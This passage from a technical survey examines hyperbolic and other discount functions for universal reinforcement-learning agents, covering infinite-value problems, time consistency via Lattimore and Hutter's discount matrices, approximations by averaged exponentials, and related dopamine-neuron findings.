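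A universal agent cannot avoid these cases without changing the weights or the class of environments. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI gives each environment a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that generates it. One such program ignores the agent's actions and gives a reward of 1 at every step. If it is 50 bits long, its weight is about 10⁻¹⁵. With hyperbolic discounting, that program alone would give every policy an infinite value, and AIXI would have no basis for choosing between actions. AIXI as defined in the paper does not have this problem because it adds up rewards only to a last step, which someone has to choose.

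Hutter divides the weighted sum of an agent's future rewards by the sum of the remaining weights, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the discount normalisation factor. A constant reward of 0.7 then has a value of 0.7, whatever the agent's age. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so normalising them this way would mean dividing by infinity.

If one instead normalises over the first n steps and lets n grow, any finite stretch's share of the weight tends to zero. The first 1,000 steps have 52% of the weight when n is a million and 35% when n is a billion. A vanishing share for the near future is a strange result for a discount function meant to represent impatience.

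The effective horizon disappears too. Hutter defines it as the number of steps it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half or less. It is 4 steps for δ = 0.8 and 14 for δ = 0.95. For the standard hyperbola, the remaining weight is infinite after any number of steps, so it never falls to half. Giving the agent a last step makes the horizon finite but dependent on the lifespan. With κ = 1, the horizon is about three quarters of the square root of the number of steps in the agent's life: 75 steps for a life of 10,000, 750 for a million, and 750,000 for a trillion. An exponential discounter's horizon would be practically the same in all three lives.

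Without a finite sum, even the overall amount of discounting is hard to state. Jamison and Jamison, in *Characterizing the Amount and Speed of Discounting Procedures*, measure how much a procedure discounts the future by the inverse of the present value of one unit per period. For the earlier beta-delta example, whose weights sum to 17.8, this is 5.6% a year. For the standard hyperbola it is zero for every κ, the same as for someone who does not discount at all.

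### Choices that need no sum

Little of this affects the experiments in earlier sections, because they use only a few of the weights. A choice between two dated rewards uses two, and a choice for several weeks at once, or between two ways of dividing work, uses a few more.

Economists who study endless streams usually exclude the problem by assumption. Chambers and colleagues, for example, assume that the weights have a finite sum, which they interpret as placing no weight "at infinity". Over an endless future, this excludes the standard hyperbola from their theory of decreasing impatience, even though economists use the hyperbola because it has that property. They add that their results also hold with a finite horizon, where the hyperbola is allowed.

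Researchers who build or model agents meet the problem more directly. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, and this requires knowing which policy is best for each possible set of rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that requiring summable weights would rule out hyperbolic discounting, so they mostly study tasks that must end. Fedus and colleagues also study only finite episodes, and explain in a footnote that hyperbolic values can otherwise be infinite even when each reward is bounded.

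### Comparing running totals

Two plans with infinite values may still be comparable by the gap between their running totals, a method economists call the *overtaking criterion*. Plan A is better than plan B if A's total weighted reward over the first N steps, minus B's, approaches a positive number or grows without limit as N increases.

This is enough to recover several obvious rankings. A reward of 2 at every step beats a reward of 1 at every step, because the difference grows logarithmically. A reward of 1 at every step starting now beats the same stream delayed by ten steps. With κ = 1, the difference is the sum of the first ten weights, about 2.9, and stays the same after the tenth step.

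Other pairs of plans have no ranking. Suppose plans A and B alternate, each paying 1 per step until its total weighted reward is at least 1 more than the other's. With κ = 1, A pays for the first step, B for the next 10 and A for the next 76, and each later run is about seven times as long as the one before. The lead keeps switching forever because the remaining weights always have an infinite sum. If the sum were finite, the remaining weight would eventually be too small for the trailing plan to catch up.

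### An agent that never starts

Even when the overtaking criterion can rank every pair of plans, there may be no best plan. Suppose an agent receives nothing while it waits, but after waiting n steps it can start collecting a reward of (n+1)/(n+2) at that step and every later one. It gets 1/2 per step if it starts at once, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on.

Compare starting after n steps with waiting once more. The extra wait costs the agent one reward of (n+1)/(n+2), and raises every later reward by

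(n+2)/(n+3) − (n+1)/(n+2) = 1/((n+2)(n+3)).

Waiting once more causes a single finite loss. The gain is a small positive number multiplied by the sum of all the later weights, which is infinite. Waiting once more is therefore always better, though the gain takes longer and longer to exceed the loss.

| Steps already waited | Reward per step if it starts now | Reward per step if it waits once more | Steps from the beginning until the extra wait pays off (κ = 1) |
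|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 137 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 521 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.923 | about 5.1 million |

An agent that waits whenever waiting once more is better will never start and will receive nothing. This is the worst possible outcome, because any plan that starts at some point ends up receiving more. The gain from waiting once more is infinite whether the agent keeps its initial weights or measures delays afresh at each step, so preference reversal is not the cause.

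Hutter describes a similar problem, which he calls "immortal agents are lazy", for an agent that does not discount. The agent receives a single reward, (k−1)/k, if it first acts at step k. An agent that will live for m steps should act at the last one, so as m goes to infinity, the agent puts off acting forever and receives nothing. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 would handle this case sensibly, because a single reward needs no infinite sum. It would act at step 2 for a reward of 1/2, since waiting until step 3 would raise the reward by only a third and reduce its weight by at least enough to cancel the gain.

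In Hutter's example, no plan is best, but acting at step 100 gives 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the upper limit for any plan. In the second example, where the reward recurs and the weights are hyperbolic, every plan falls infinitely far behind the next one, so no plan is even close to best. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, warn that nearly optimal policies need not exist when the weights have no finite sum, unless one restricts the environments.

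With α = 2 and κ still 1, the agent in the waiting example starts at once. The weights add up to 1.64, so starting immediately is worth 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82. Waiting one step is worth 0.667 × 0.64 = 0.43, and longer waits are worth even less. With α = 1.1, the best plan at the beginning is to wait seven steps. A finite sum gives the agent a best plan, but that plan depends heavily on α. At α = 2, the agent receives 0.5 a step forever, although waiting eight steps would have brought it 0.9 a step from then on.

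## Keeping the hyperbolic shape with a finite value

The infinite sum comes from the endless tail of the curve, so it should be possible to change the tail and keep the part that matters for choices like the one between $100 and $110. There are several ways to do this. In all of them, the agent still measures delays from the present at each step and applies the same curve, so it remains time inconsistent. They differ mainly in how much the agent's behaviour depends on a number its designer has to pick.

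### Raising the exponent

In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter suggested replacing 1/(1+κt) with (1+κt)^(−α) for some α above 1, which makes the sum finite. They added that the new weights have similar properties if α is close to 1.

For short delays, raising α slightly above 1 barely changes the predictions. The person with κ = 0.2 per day, who switches to the $100 five days before it is due, would switch about two and a half hours earlier with α = 1.01, and about a day earlier with α = 1.1. Her discount rate in continuous time, ακ/(1+κt), still falls towards zero as the delay grows. If the curve reflects an unknown hazard rate, the change is just as hard to notice. Raising α from 1 to 1.01 multiplies the probability density at each rate λ by a factor proportional to λ^0.01, so the density at one rate falls by only 13% relative to the density at a rate a million times higher.

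The effective horizon behaves very differently. In continuous time, the weight beyond a delay h is

∫ₕ^∞ (1+κt)^(−α) dt = (1+κh)^(−(α−1)) / (κ(α−1)).

Setting h = 0 gives the total, 1/(κ(α−1)). The remaining weight is half of the total when (1+κh)^(α−1) = 2, so the half-weight horizon is

h = (2^(1/(α−1)) − 1)/κ.

| Exponent α | Weight at delay 1 (κ = 1) | Weight at delay 10 (κ = 1) | Half-weight horizon |
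|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.091 | none |
| 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.089 | about 10³⁰/κ |
| 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.072 | 1,023/κ |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.027 | 3/κ |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1/κ |

For the person with κ = 0.2 per day, half of the total weight lies within 5 days if α is 2, within 14 years if α is 1.1, and within about 10²⁸ years if α is 1.01. Half is an arbitrary share, but a larger share widens the gap between these delays. Covering 90% of the weight takes a delay of 9/κ if α is 2 and about 10¹⁰/κ if α is 1.1.

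The horizon affects what the agent does. In the earlier example, where an agent can wait for a better permanent reward, the best initial wait with κ = 1 rises from seven steps to nearly a hundred when α falls from 1.1 to 1.01. As α approaches 1, the best wait grows without limit, and the agent behaves more and more like the one that never starts.

Raising the exponent therefore gives every policy a finite value in every environment, and leaves the short-run curve almost unchanged if α is near 1. But the horizon is most sensitive to α near 1, and choices over short delays cannot be used to distinguish an α of 1.01 from 1.1 with any confidence. Weitzman's curve, with α = 1.78 and κ = 0.0225 per year, has a horizon of about 64 years, but its exponent came from economists' opinions about long-term projects. The designer of an artificial agent would also need another source for α, because the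 hyperbolic shape does not determine it.

### Cutting off the future

Another way to make the sum finite is to keep the weights 1/(1+κt) up to some point and give no weight to anything after it. The cut-off can be a fixed time step, such as step 10,000, or a fixed number of steps ahead of the present, such as 10,000 steps from now. Lattimore and Hutter discuss both for an agent that otherwise doesn't discount, and call them *fixed lifetime* and *constant horizon*.

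With a fixed lifetime and no other discounting, the agent is time consistent, because each date counts either fully or not at all, no matter when the agent considers it. Adding hyperbolic discounting before the cut-off removes this consistency. A person with κ = 0.2 who knows that she will die in forty years still switches to the $100 five days ahead. The designer must also know the last date in advance, and Lattimore and Hutter point out that a fixed lifetime makes it meaningless to ask how the agent behaves in the long run.

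A moving window needs no last date, but it causes additional preference reversals. Suppose the same person gives no weight to anything 30 or more days away, and can have $100 on day 29 or $110 on day 30. On day 0 the $110 is outside her window, so she prefers the $100. On day 1 the $110 is worth 16.2 to her and the $100 is worth 15.2, so she prefers the $110. She switches back to the $100 when it is less than five days away. Her first switch is from the smaller, sooner reward to the larger, later one, which the ordinary hyperbola never produces. With some windows, an agent can put off a reward forever.

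The total weight, at least, depends only weakly on where the cut-off falls. In the earlier bargain, which a hyperbolic discounter with an endless future always refuses, the agent gets some pleasure now but loses 1 at every later step. With κ = 1 and a life of a thousand steps, the agent accepts if the pleasure is worth more than 6.5. This threshold rises to 13.4 for a life of a million steps and 20.3 for a billion. Each thousandfold increase in lifespan adds only 6.9 to the threshold, whereas for an agent that did not discount, it would multiply the threshold by about a thousand.

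Misjudging the cut-off by a factor of ten thus changes the total by only 2.3. Such an error matters much less than an error in choosing α, although the half-weight horizon still grows with the square root of the agent's lifespan.

Lattimore and Hutter also bound the harm a moving window can do. They start with time-consistent, summable weights and suppose the agent can look only N steps ahead, perhaps because looking further takes too much computation. Measured by the agent's truncated weights at the first step, its later changes of plan reduce its discounted reward by at most the sum of the original weights from about step N to step 2N. For exponential weights with δ = 0.8 and N = 20, that sum is less than 0.06, and a long enough window makes it arbitrarily small.

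This reassurance doesn't apply to hyperbolic weights. If the weight of step t is 1/t, the weights from step N to step 2N add up to about ln 2, or 0.69, however large N is. As a share of the total weight, the bound falls slowly, from 9% with a window of a thousand steps to 5% with a window of a million. The agent may lose nothing, but this argument can't rule out a loss.

### Restricting the environments

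Another option is to keep the hyperbolic weights and exclude environments in which they produce an infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter assume that the expected value still to come after step t approaches zero as t grows. Summable weights meet this condition in every environment, because rewards are at most 1 and so the value still to come can't exceed the sum of the remaining weights. Hyperbolic weights meet it only if the rewards diminish over time.

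A game that always ends by a known step meets the condition, but an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 at every step forever does not. Rewards that approach zero can also fail it. If the reward at step t is 1/ln t, the hyperbolic total is infinite because the terms 1/(t ln t) shrink too slowly. A reward of 1/(ln t)² shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite.

The condition guarantees that a best policy exists, which Lattimore and Hutter prove in three steps. First, they define two policies as close if both choose the same actions in every possible history for a long time. Because the agent has finitely many actions and observations, any infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a single policy. Second, the proof shows that close policies have nearly equal values, because little value remains by the time the two differ. Third, a continuous function on a set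 with this subsequence property must reach its maximum, so some policy is best.

In the 2011 version, Lattimore and Hutter required the remaining value to approach zero for each policy separately. The later version requires it to vanish *uniformly*, which means that the largest remaining value any policy can have after step t must approach zero as t grows. The proof fails without this stronger condition. To show that values vary continuously near a policy, the proof considers other policies that agree with it for longer and longer. Under the weaker condition, the remaining value of each of these policies may become small only after it diverges from the original, so their values need not approach the original's value.

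To see the difference, let κ = 1 and suppose the agent receives nothing while it waits. If it stops waiting after n steps, it receives a run of about 1.7n rewards and then nothing more. The hyperbolic weights from delay n to delay 2.7n add up to about ln 2.7, or roughly 1, so the run is worth about the same for any n. Rewards between 0 and 1 can therefore make the whole run worth exactly (n+1)/(n+2) at step 0.

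| Steps waited | Length of the run | Value at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 172 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1,719 | 0.999 |
| for ever | none | 0 |

Every policy here eventually earns nothing more, because its run ends or never begins, so the environment meets the 2011 condition. But no policy is best, since waiting longer is always worth slightly more and waiting forever is worth nothing. The later condition excludes this environment because, after any number of steps, some policy still has a run worth nearly 1 ahead of it.

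The failure is mild here, because an agent that waits 1,000 steps gets within 0.001 of the upper limit. In the earlier example with a permanent reward, no plan came close to being best.

The same restriction would allow an agent not to discount at all. Lattimore and Hutter credit this idea to Shane Legg and Hutter, who argued that a discount function is unnecessary because the environment can already include a preference for early rewards or the risk in waiting for late ones. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, but note that a discount function lets the designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

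Restricting the environments is the only fix that leaves the curve 1/(1+κt) unchanged. This restriction is reasonable for an agent whose task is sure to end, but not for a universal agent, which must consider every computable environment.

### Averaging exponential curves

Fedus and colleagues wanted to discount hyperbolically while still using standard learning algorithms, and their solution also gave a finite sum. Many of these algorithms estimate the value of an action as the reward at this step plus δ times the estimated value of the next situation. The same shortcut made beta-delta weights convenient for Laibson, but it fails for hyperbolic weights.

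Their solution rewrites Sozou's average over hazard rates as an average over discount factors. With κ = 1, averaging δ^t over all values of δ between 0 and 1 gives

∫₀¹ δ^t dδ = 1/(1+t),

and for other values of κ one averages δ^(κt) instead. The same average holds for values as well as weights, as long as the sums are finite, so the hyperbolic value of a policy is the average of its exponential values. The agent learns its values at several discount factors at once and replaces the integral with a weighted sum. Fedus and colleagues note that Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish had used a similar idea in 2009, with a set of simple agents that each had its own discount factor and voted on what to do.

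A small version of the approximation uses five factors, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a weight of one fifth.

| Delay | Hyperbolic weight (κ = 1) | Average of five exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000005 |

The average and the hyperbolic curve agree closely at first. Later only the largest discount factor matters, so the average becomes exponential. Its weights add up to about 3.6, while the hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum. Fedus and colleagues cluster their discount factors near 1, which makes the match last longer but doesn't make it permanent.

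Any finite set of factors below 1 has a largest member, δ_max, and the combined weights can add up to no more than 1/(1−δ_max). If the integral simply stops at δ_max, the weights are proportional to

δ_max^t/(1+κt).

Azfar got this curve by adding ordinary impatience to Sozou's model. With κ = 1, its sum is 4.7 for δ_max = 0.99, 6.9 for 0.999 and 9.2 for 0.9999. Each tenfold increase in 1/(1−δ_max) adds about 2.3, just as each tenfold increase in the agent's lifespan did, so the largest factor acts as a gradual version of the moving window. Fedus and colleagues capped the largest factor because factors very close to 1 can make learning unstable.

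The cap keeps the discount rate from falling below a minimum, which is about 1% per day if δ_max is 0.99 per day. The person with κ = 0.2 then switches to the $100 about six days ahead instead of five. But she would never wait a day for $101, although under the full hyperbola she preferred the $101 until 95 days before the $100 was due.

Fedus and colleagues tested the approximation in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses once among several paths. Each path's length in steps is the square of its reward, so a path with a reward of 2 is 4 steps long. In each test episode, the agent faced a constant hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05 per step. The path with a reward of 10 is then worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100), or 1.67.

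| Method | Mean squared error of the path values |
|---|---|
| Combined factors, correct κ (0.05) | 0.002 |
| Combined factors, κ twice too high | 0.493 |
| Best single exponential factor | 0.566 |
| Combined factors, κ half the correct value | 0.814 |

With the right κ, the combined estimate was far more accurate than any single exponential. Fedus and colleagues argue that hyperbolic discounting is also more robust when κ is wrong, but their results only partly support this, since halving κ gave a larger error than the best exponential did. When they drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic error (0.235) was only slightly below the best exponential error (0.266). Lowering the cap δ_max from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

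Fedus and colleagues then applied the method to Atari games by adding it to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, using ten discount factors with a maximum of 0.99. The hyperbolic version beat the original in 14 of 19 games. They also ran a control that learned the same ten sets of values but chose its actions using a single exponential factor, and it did almost as well. The improvement therefore came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, which gave the agent a better internal description of the game, not from acting on a hyperbolic curve. Across all 60 games in their results, the control scored higher than Rainbow in 39 and lower in 18.

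The Atari games were a poor test of hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues say it should help only when the hazard is uncertain and the agent has to choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. The only hazard they describe in the games is a narrow one, from a setting that sometimes made the agent's actions unreliable.

The average equals the hyperbolic value only if all the exponential values refer to the same future behaviour. Q-learning, the standard algorithm that Fedus and colleagues build on, assumes that the agent will later do whatever is best by the discount factor in question. For example, Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, with κ = 1, can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, which are worth 8 and 10 on Monday. The 16 is worth more under discount factors below 0.53, and the 30 is worth more under higher ones. Averaging the value of the better option under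 each factor gives 10.8, which the agent cannot get because it cannot take both rewards. Pathworld avoids the problem because the agent decides only once.

The later paper *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) uses the same sum of exponentials to approximate discount functions in general, with little reliance on the hyperbola. It notes that the sum remains well defined over an endless future because the proportion of value kept at each further step approaches the largest factor, which is below 1. It also points out that the method produces a *stationary* policy, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, and that such a policy cannot represent a preference reversal. The method can therefore approximate the hyperbolic curve, but it cannot model how people change their minds.

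Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed hyperbolic weights with learned ones. Their agent uses ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 and learns how to weight them in each situation. In ten runs on three successive grid tasks, it scored between 36 and 40 out of about 40. On the last task it always reached a large reward before a time limit, although in five runs it put more weight on factors that did not suit the task. Because the factors include 1, the agent's values are finite only if its episodes end.

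### Several timescales in the brain

Neuroscientists have found something like this set of exponentials in animals. Neurons that release dopamine respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it gets, much like the error signal in a learning algorithm. The usual model gives all these neurons the same discount factor.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled a different delay before water arrived, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. The neurons responded less to odours that signalled longer delays, and the drop was much steeper in some neurons than in others. An exponential curve fitted the neurons' responses better than a hyperbola did, and each neuron had its own discount factor. A neuron's factor in this task was correlated with its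 factor in a second task, which suggests that the factor is a lasting property of the cell.

The differences between neurons' discount factors carry information about a reward's delay that a single value would lose. A strong response from one neuron could mean a small reward soon or a large one later, but the pattern across neurons depends on the delay and not on the size. Masset and colleagues reconstructed the expected time of the reward from the recorded responses better than they could with a model in which every neuron had the average factor. In their simulations, a network that received values at several discount factors could also reliably output the hyperbolic value of a cue, while a network with only one factor could not.

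Other recordings give similar results. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum, a region deep in the brain, discount future rewards at different rates. In a companion to Masset's study, researchers at the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) found that dopamine neurons together represent a range of possible reward times and sizes.

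An average over neurons with different discount factors can look hyperbolic even though no single neuron discounts hyperbolically, just as it can for a group of people. This is a plausible mechanism for the pigeons' hyperbolic choices, but the mice in the odour task did not choose between delayed rewards, so the recordings do not show that animals decide by averaging in this way. If they do, the weights they give to future rewards have a finite sum, because a brain has finitely many neurons and each has a discount factor below 1.

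## Weights tied to the agent's age

An agent that measures delays from the present remains time inconsistent even if the tail of its hyperbolic discount function is reduced to make the sum finite. Researchers who study universal agents usually assign a fixed weight to each date in the agent's life instead, and choose weights with a finite sum. Every policy then has a finite value and the agent keeps to its plans, but its impatience depends on its age rather than on how soon a reward will arrive.

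### The discount matrix

An agent that decides at many steps needs a list of weights for each step. Lattimore and Hutter collect these lists in a *discount matrix*. The entry d(k,t) is the weight that the agent, deciding at step k, gives to a reward at step t. The lists can differ, so the matrix can describe an agent whose outlook changes with age. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of people, who plan a few months ahead as children and think about retirement as adults.

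In Samuelson's model, d(k,t) depends only on the delay t−k. Lattimore and Hutter call such a matrix *sliding*, because the same list of weights moves along with the agent. The table compares the sliding hyperbola (κ = 1) with weights of 1/(t(t+1)) tied to dates.

| Matrix and time of decision | Reward at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, at step 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
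| Sliding, at step 2 | past | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sliding, at step 3 | past | past | 1 | 1/2 |
| Age-based, at step 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Age-based, at step 2 | past | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Age-based, at step 3 | past | past | 1/12 | 1/20 |

Under the sliding matrix, a reward at step 4 is worth three quarters as much as one at step 3 when the agent decides at step 1, but only half as much when the agent decides at step 3. Under the age-based matrix, the reward at step 4 is worth three fifths as much at either decision step.

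### Which agents keep to their plans

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem covers every discount matrix. The agent is time consistent exactly when, for each step k, there is a positive number c with

d(k,t) = c·d(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

The number c may differ from step to step but must be the same for all dates in one list. Each later list is therefore the first list with the past dates removed and the remaining weights possibly rescaled.

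Such an agent is consistent. From step k onwards, each policy's value under the list for step k is c times its value under the first list. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number does not change their order, so the same policies are best under both lists.

For the converse, suppose the list for step k is not a multiple of the first list. Some date may have a positive weight in one list and zero in the other. An environment can then offer a choice between a reward of 1 and no reward on that date. The agent prefers the reward under one list and is indifferent under the other, so the sets of best policies differ.

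Otherwise there are two dates, t₁ and t₂, whose weights have a different ratio in each list. Suppose the environment offers a choice between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂, with r halfway between d(1,t₂)/d(1,t₁) and d(k,t₂)/d(k,t₁). The agent prefers the reward at t₂ when the ratio is above r and the reward at t₁ when it is below r. One ratio is above r and the other is below, so the agent's preference reverses between step 1 and step k.

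The proof also gives a method for finding a reversal. For the hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.2 per day and payments on days 30 and 31, the ratio of the day-31 weight to the day-30 weight is 7/7.2, or 0.972, on day 0 and 1/1.2, or 0.833, on day 30. The midpoint of these ratios is 0.903, so a choice between $90.30 on day 30 and $100 on day 31 produces a reversal. On day 0 she plans to wait for the $100, but on day 30 she takes the $90.30.

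The theorem doesn't require the weights to have a finite sum, because these test environments contain at most two rewards. An agent that gave each date t the weight 1/(1+κt), and never restarted t from a later date, would be consistent, like the woman who updates her beliefs about an unknown hazard rate as she survives. But the sum of its weights would still be infinite. Tying weights to dates removes only the inconsistency, so the designer must separately choose weights with a finite sum.

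### Strotz's theorem

The theorem gives a short proof of Strotz's result that only exponential weights are consistent when the matrix is sliding. In a sliding matrix, d(2,t) equals d(1,t−1), and if the matrix is also consistent, d(2,t) equals c·d(1,t). Each weight is therefore the same fraction δ = 1/c of the one before.

Lattimore and Hutter let weights range from 0 to 1, so δ cannot be more than 1. If δ equals 1, the agent gives every reward the same weight, and the weights add up to infinity. The theorem also rules out an agent that cares only about the present step, with weights 1, 0, 0 and so on. At step 1 such an agent is indifferent between plans for step 2, but it will prefer one of them once step 2 arrives.

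A designer who wants consistency can therefore keep sliding weights and accept the exponential form, or choose another form and tie it to dates.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Any list of weights tied to dates gives a consistent agent, so consistency does not help choose between lists. Hutter compares them by their half-weight horizons.

| Weight of step k | Weight left from step k on | Half-weight horizon at age k | Horizon at age 1,000 |
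|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to step m, then 0 | m−k+1 | (m−k+1)/2 | about 4,500 (m = 10,000) |
| δ^k | δ^k/(1−δ) | ln 2/ln(1/δ) | 14 (δ = 0.95) |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | 1,000 |
| k^(−α), with α > 1 | about k^(1−α)/(α−1) | about (2^(1/(α−1)) − 1)·k | about 1 million (α = 1.1) |
| 1/(k ln²k), from k = 2 | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 1 million |

An exponential discounter has the same horizon all its life. With a fixed lifetime, the horizon shrinks as the end approaches. For the last three lists, the horizon grows with age.

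The weights 1/(k(k+1)) are the easiest to work with because each equals 1/k − 1/(k+1). In the sum from step k onwards, every term except the first 1/k cancels. The remaining weight is therefore 1/k at age k and 1/(2k) at age 2k, so the horizon is exactly k. For 1/(k ln²k), the remaining weight is about 1/ln k, which halves when the age is squared because squaring the age doubles its logarithm.

The power weights k^(−α) are closely related to the generalised hyperbola. At age k, the weight of a reward t steps ahead is

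(k+t)^(−α) = k^(−α) · (1+t/k)^(−α).

The factor k^(−α) is the same for every reward, so the agent discounts by a generalised hyperbola with κ = 1/k. The curve is hyperbolic at every age but becomes less steep as the agent gets older. The horizon is still very sensitive to α when α is near 1.

Hutter recommends weights close to 1/k² because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale. With exponential weights, the designer must pick a δ, and for any constant horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Hutter notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

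A growing horizon can also help an agent learn. Suppose it chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. Trying the machine that looks worse lowers its expected winnings now, but may reveal that this machine pays more, which would raise its winnings for the rest of its life. An exponential discounter puts a limited value on those future winnings, so it can stop experimenting too early and stay with the worse machine forever. With power weights, the future matters more relative to the loss from one try as the agent ages. Hutter showed in earlier work that such an agent can eventually do as well on these problems as one that knew the payout rates from the start.

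A growing horizon can make learning impossible in less forgiving environments. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether an agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value can shrink to zero in every deterministic computable environment. They found such an agent for exponential weights, although no program can compute its choices, and proved that none exists for the weights 1/(k(k+1)).

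An example with two buttons shows why. In the first environment, one button always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other 0.4. The second environment is the same, except that if the agent presses the 0.4 button at every step from some late step t to step 2t, each further press gives 1. At age t, half of the remaining weight lies between steps t and 2t, so this plan has a normalised value of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for always pressing the other button.

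To discover the hidden reward, the agent would have to press the poorer button for as long as it has already lived. If it kept running such tests in the first environment, it would lose a fixed amount of value over a fixed share of its life, and its average shortfall would not approach zero. So it must stop testing at some step. But in another environment the hidden reward can come after that step, and there the agent always falls short by about 0.2. An exponential discounter avoids the problem because only rewards within its constant horizon matter much, so its tests can take up a shrinking share of its life.

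### The universal discount

Weights can fall even more slowly than 1/(k ln²k) and still have a finite sum. The extreme case gives step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs k, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Tossing a fair coin for each bit produces a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the weights do too.

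No computable function of age sets an upper limit on this agent's horizon. Suppose there were a computable function f such that, at every age k, at least half of the remaining weight lay before age f(k). If we started at age 1 and applied f repeatedly, the weight remaining after n applications would be at most 2^(−n). But a short program can compute the age reached after n applications from the instructions for f and the number n, which together take about 2 log₂n bits plus a constant. That age therefore has a weight of at least some constant divided by n². For large n this is more than 2^(−n), which contradicts the assumption.

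These weights are called universal because, up to a constant factor, they give every date at least as much weight as any computable list with a finite sum. A reward at step 1,000,000 counts for more than one at a typical step just before it, because 1,000,000 has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size. No program can compute K exactly, so a designer could only approximate the weights from below, by searching for shorter and shorter programs.

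### Patience without reversals

An agent with weights tied to dates can give the same answers as a hyperbolic discounter on a single day. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a reward at step k+1 is worth k/(k+2) times as much as the same reward at step k. If each step is a day, the agent prefers $100 on day 1 to $110 on day 2, because the $110 is worth only a third as much as it would be on day 1, or about $37. But it prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, because the $110 is worth as much as 110 × 30/32, or about $103, on day 30.

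The agent still prefers the $110 when day 30 arrives. No matter when it chooses, it takes the smaller payment if that payment falls before day 20 and waits for the larger one if it falls after day 20. Like some students in Halevy's experiment, it violates stationarity and time invariance but is time consistent, so it never abandons a plan.

Weights tied to dates therefore cannot represent the behaviour that interested psychologists in hyperbolic discounting, in which a person becomes impatient again with every new temptation. For example, someone may choose fruit for next week, take chocolate when the day comes, and do the same again years later.

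Hutter finds it plausible that people of age k usually plan no more than about the next k years. That seems reasonable for a ten-year-old, but few eighty-year-olds plan eighty years ahead. An artificial agent's age also depends on when the count begins. If someone resets the count to step 1, half of the agent's weight falls on the next step, however long the agent has been running.

### Average reward

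An agent could instead maximise its long-run average reward, the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + ... + r_m)/m

as m grows. This amounts to weighting all steps equally up to a last step m and then moving that step further and further away. With rewards between 0 and 1 the average can never be infinite, and the designer does not have to choose a horizon.

The drawback is that no finite period affects the limit, so a finite delay does not lower the average. In the earlier example, an agent can wait n steps for a permanent reward of (n+1)/(n+2). Its long-run average is then also (n+1)/(n+2), which increases with n, so an immortal agent never stops waiting and its average is zero.

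With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the agent would start at once. At age k, starting is worth k/(k+1) after normalisation. Waiting one step leaves k/(k+1) of the remaining weight for a reward of (k+1)/(k+2), so waiting is worth only k/(k+2), and longer waits are worth even less.

Despite this difference, average and discounted values are closely related. Hutter proves that, for a fixed sequence of rewards, the long-run average equals the limit of the normalised discounted value as the agent grows older, provided both limits exist. The result holds for any bounded rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

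Either limit may fail to exist, as the next table shows. The first sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The other two alternate between runs of ones and runs of zeros. In one of them, each run is one term longer than the run before it, and in the other, each run is twice as long.

| Rewards | Long-run average | Exponential (δ = 0.8) | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/(k ln²k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.5 | swings between 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
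| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 0.5 | swings between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.5 |

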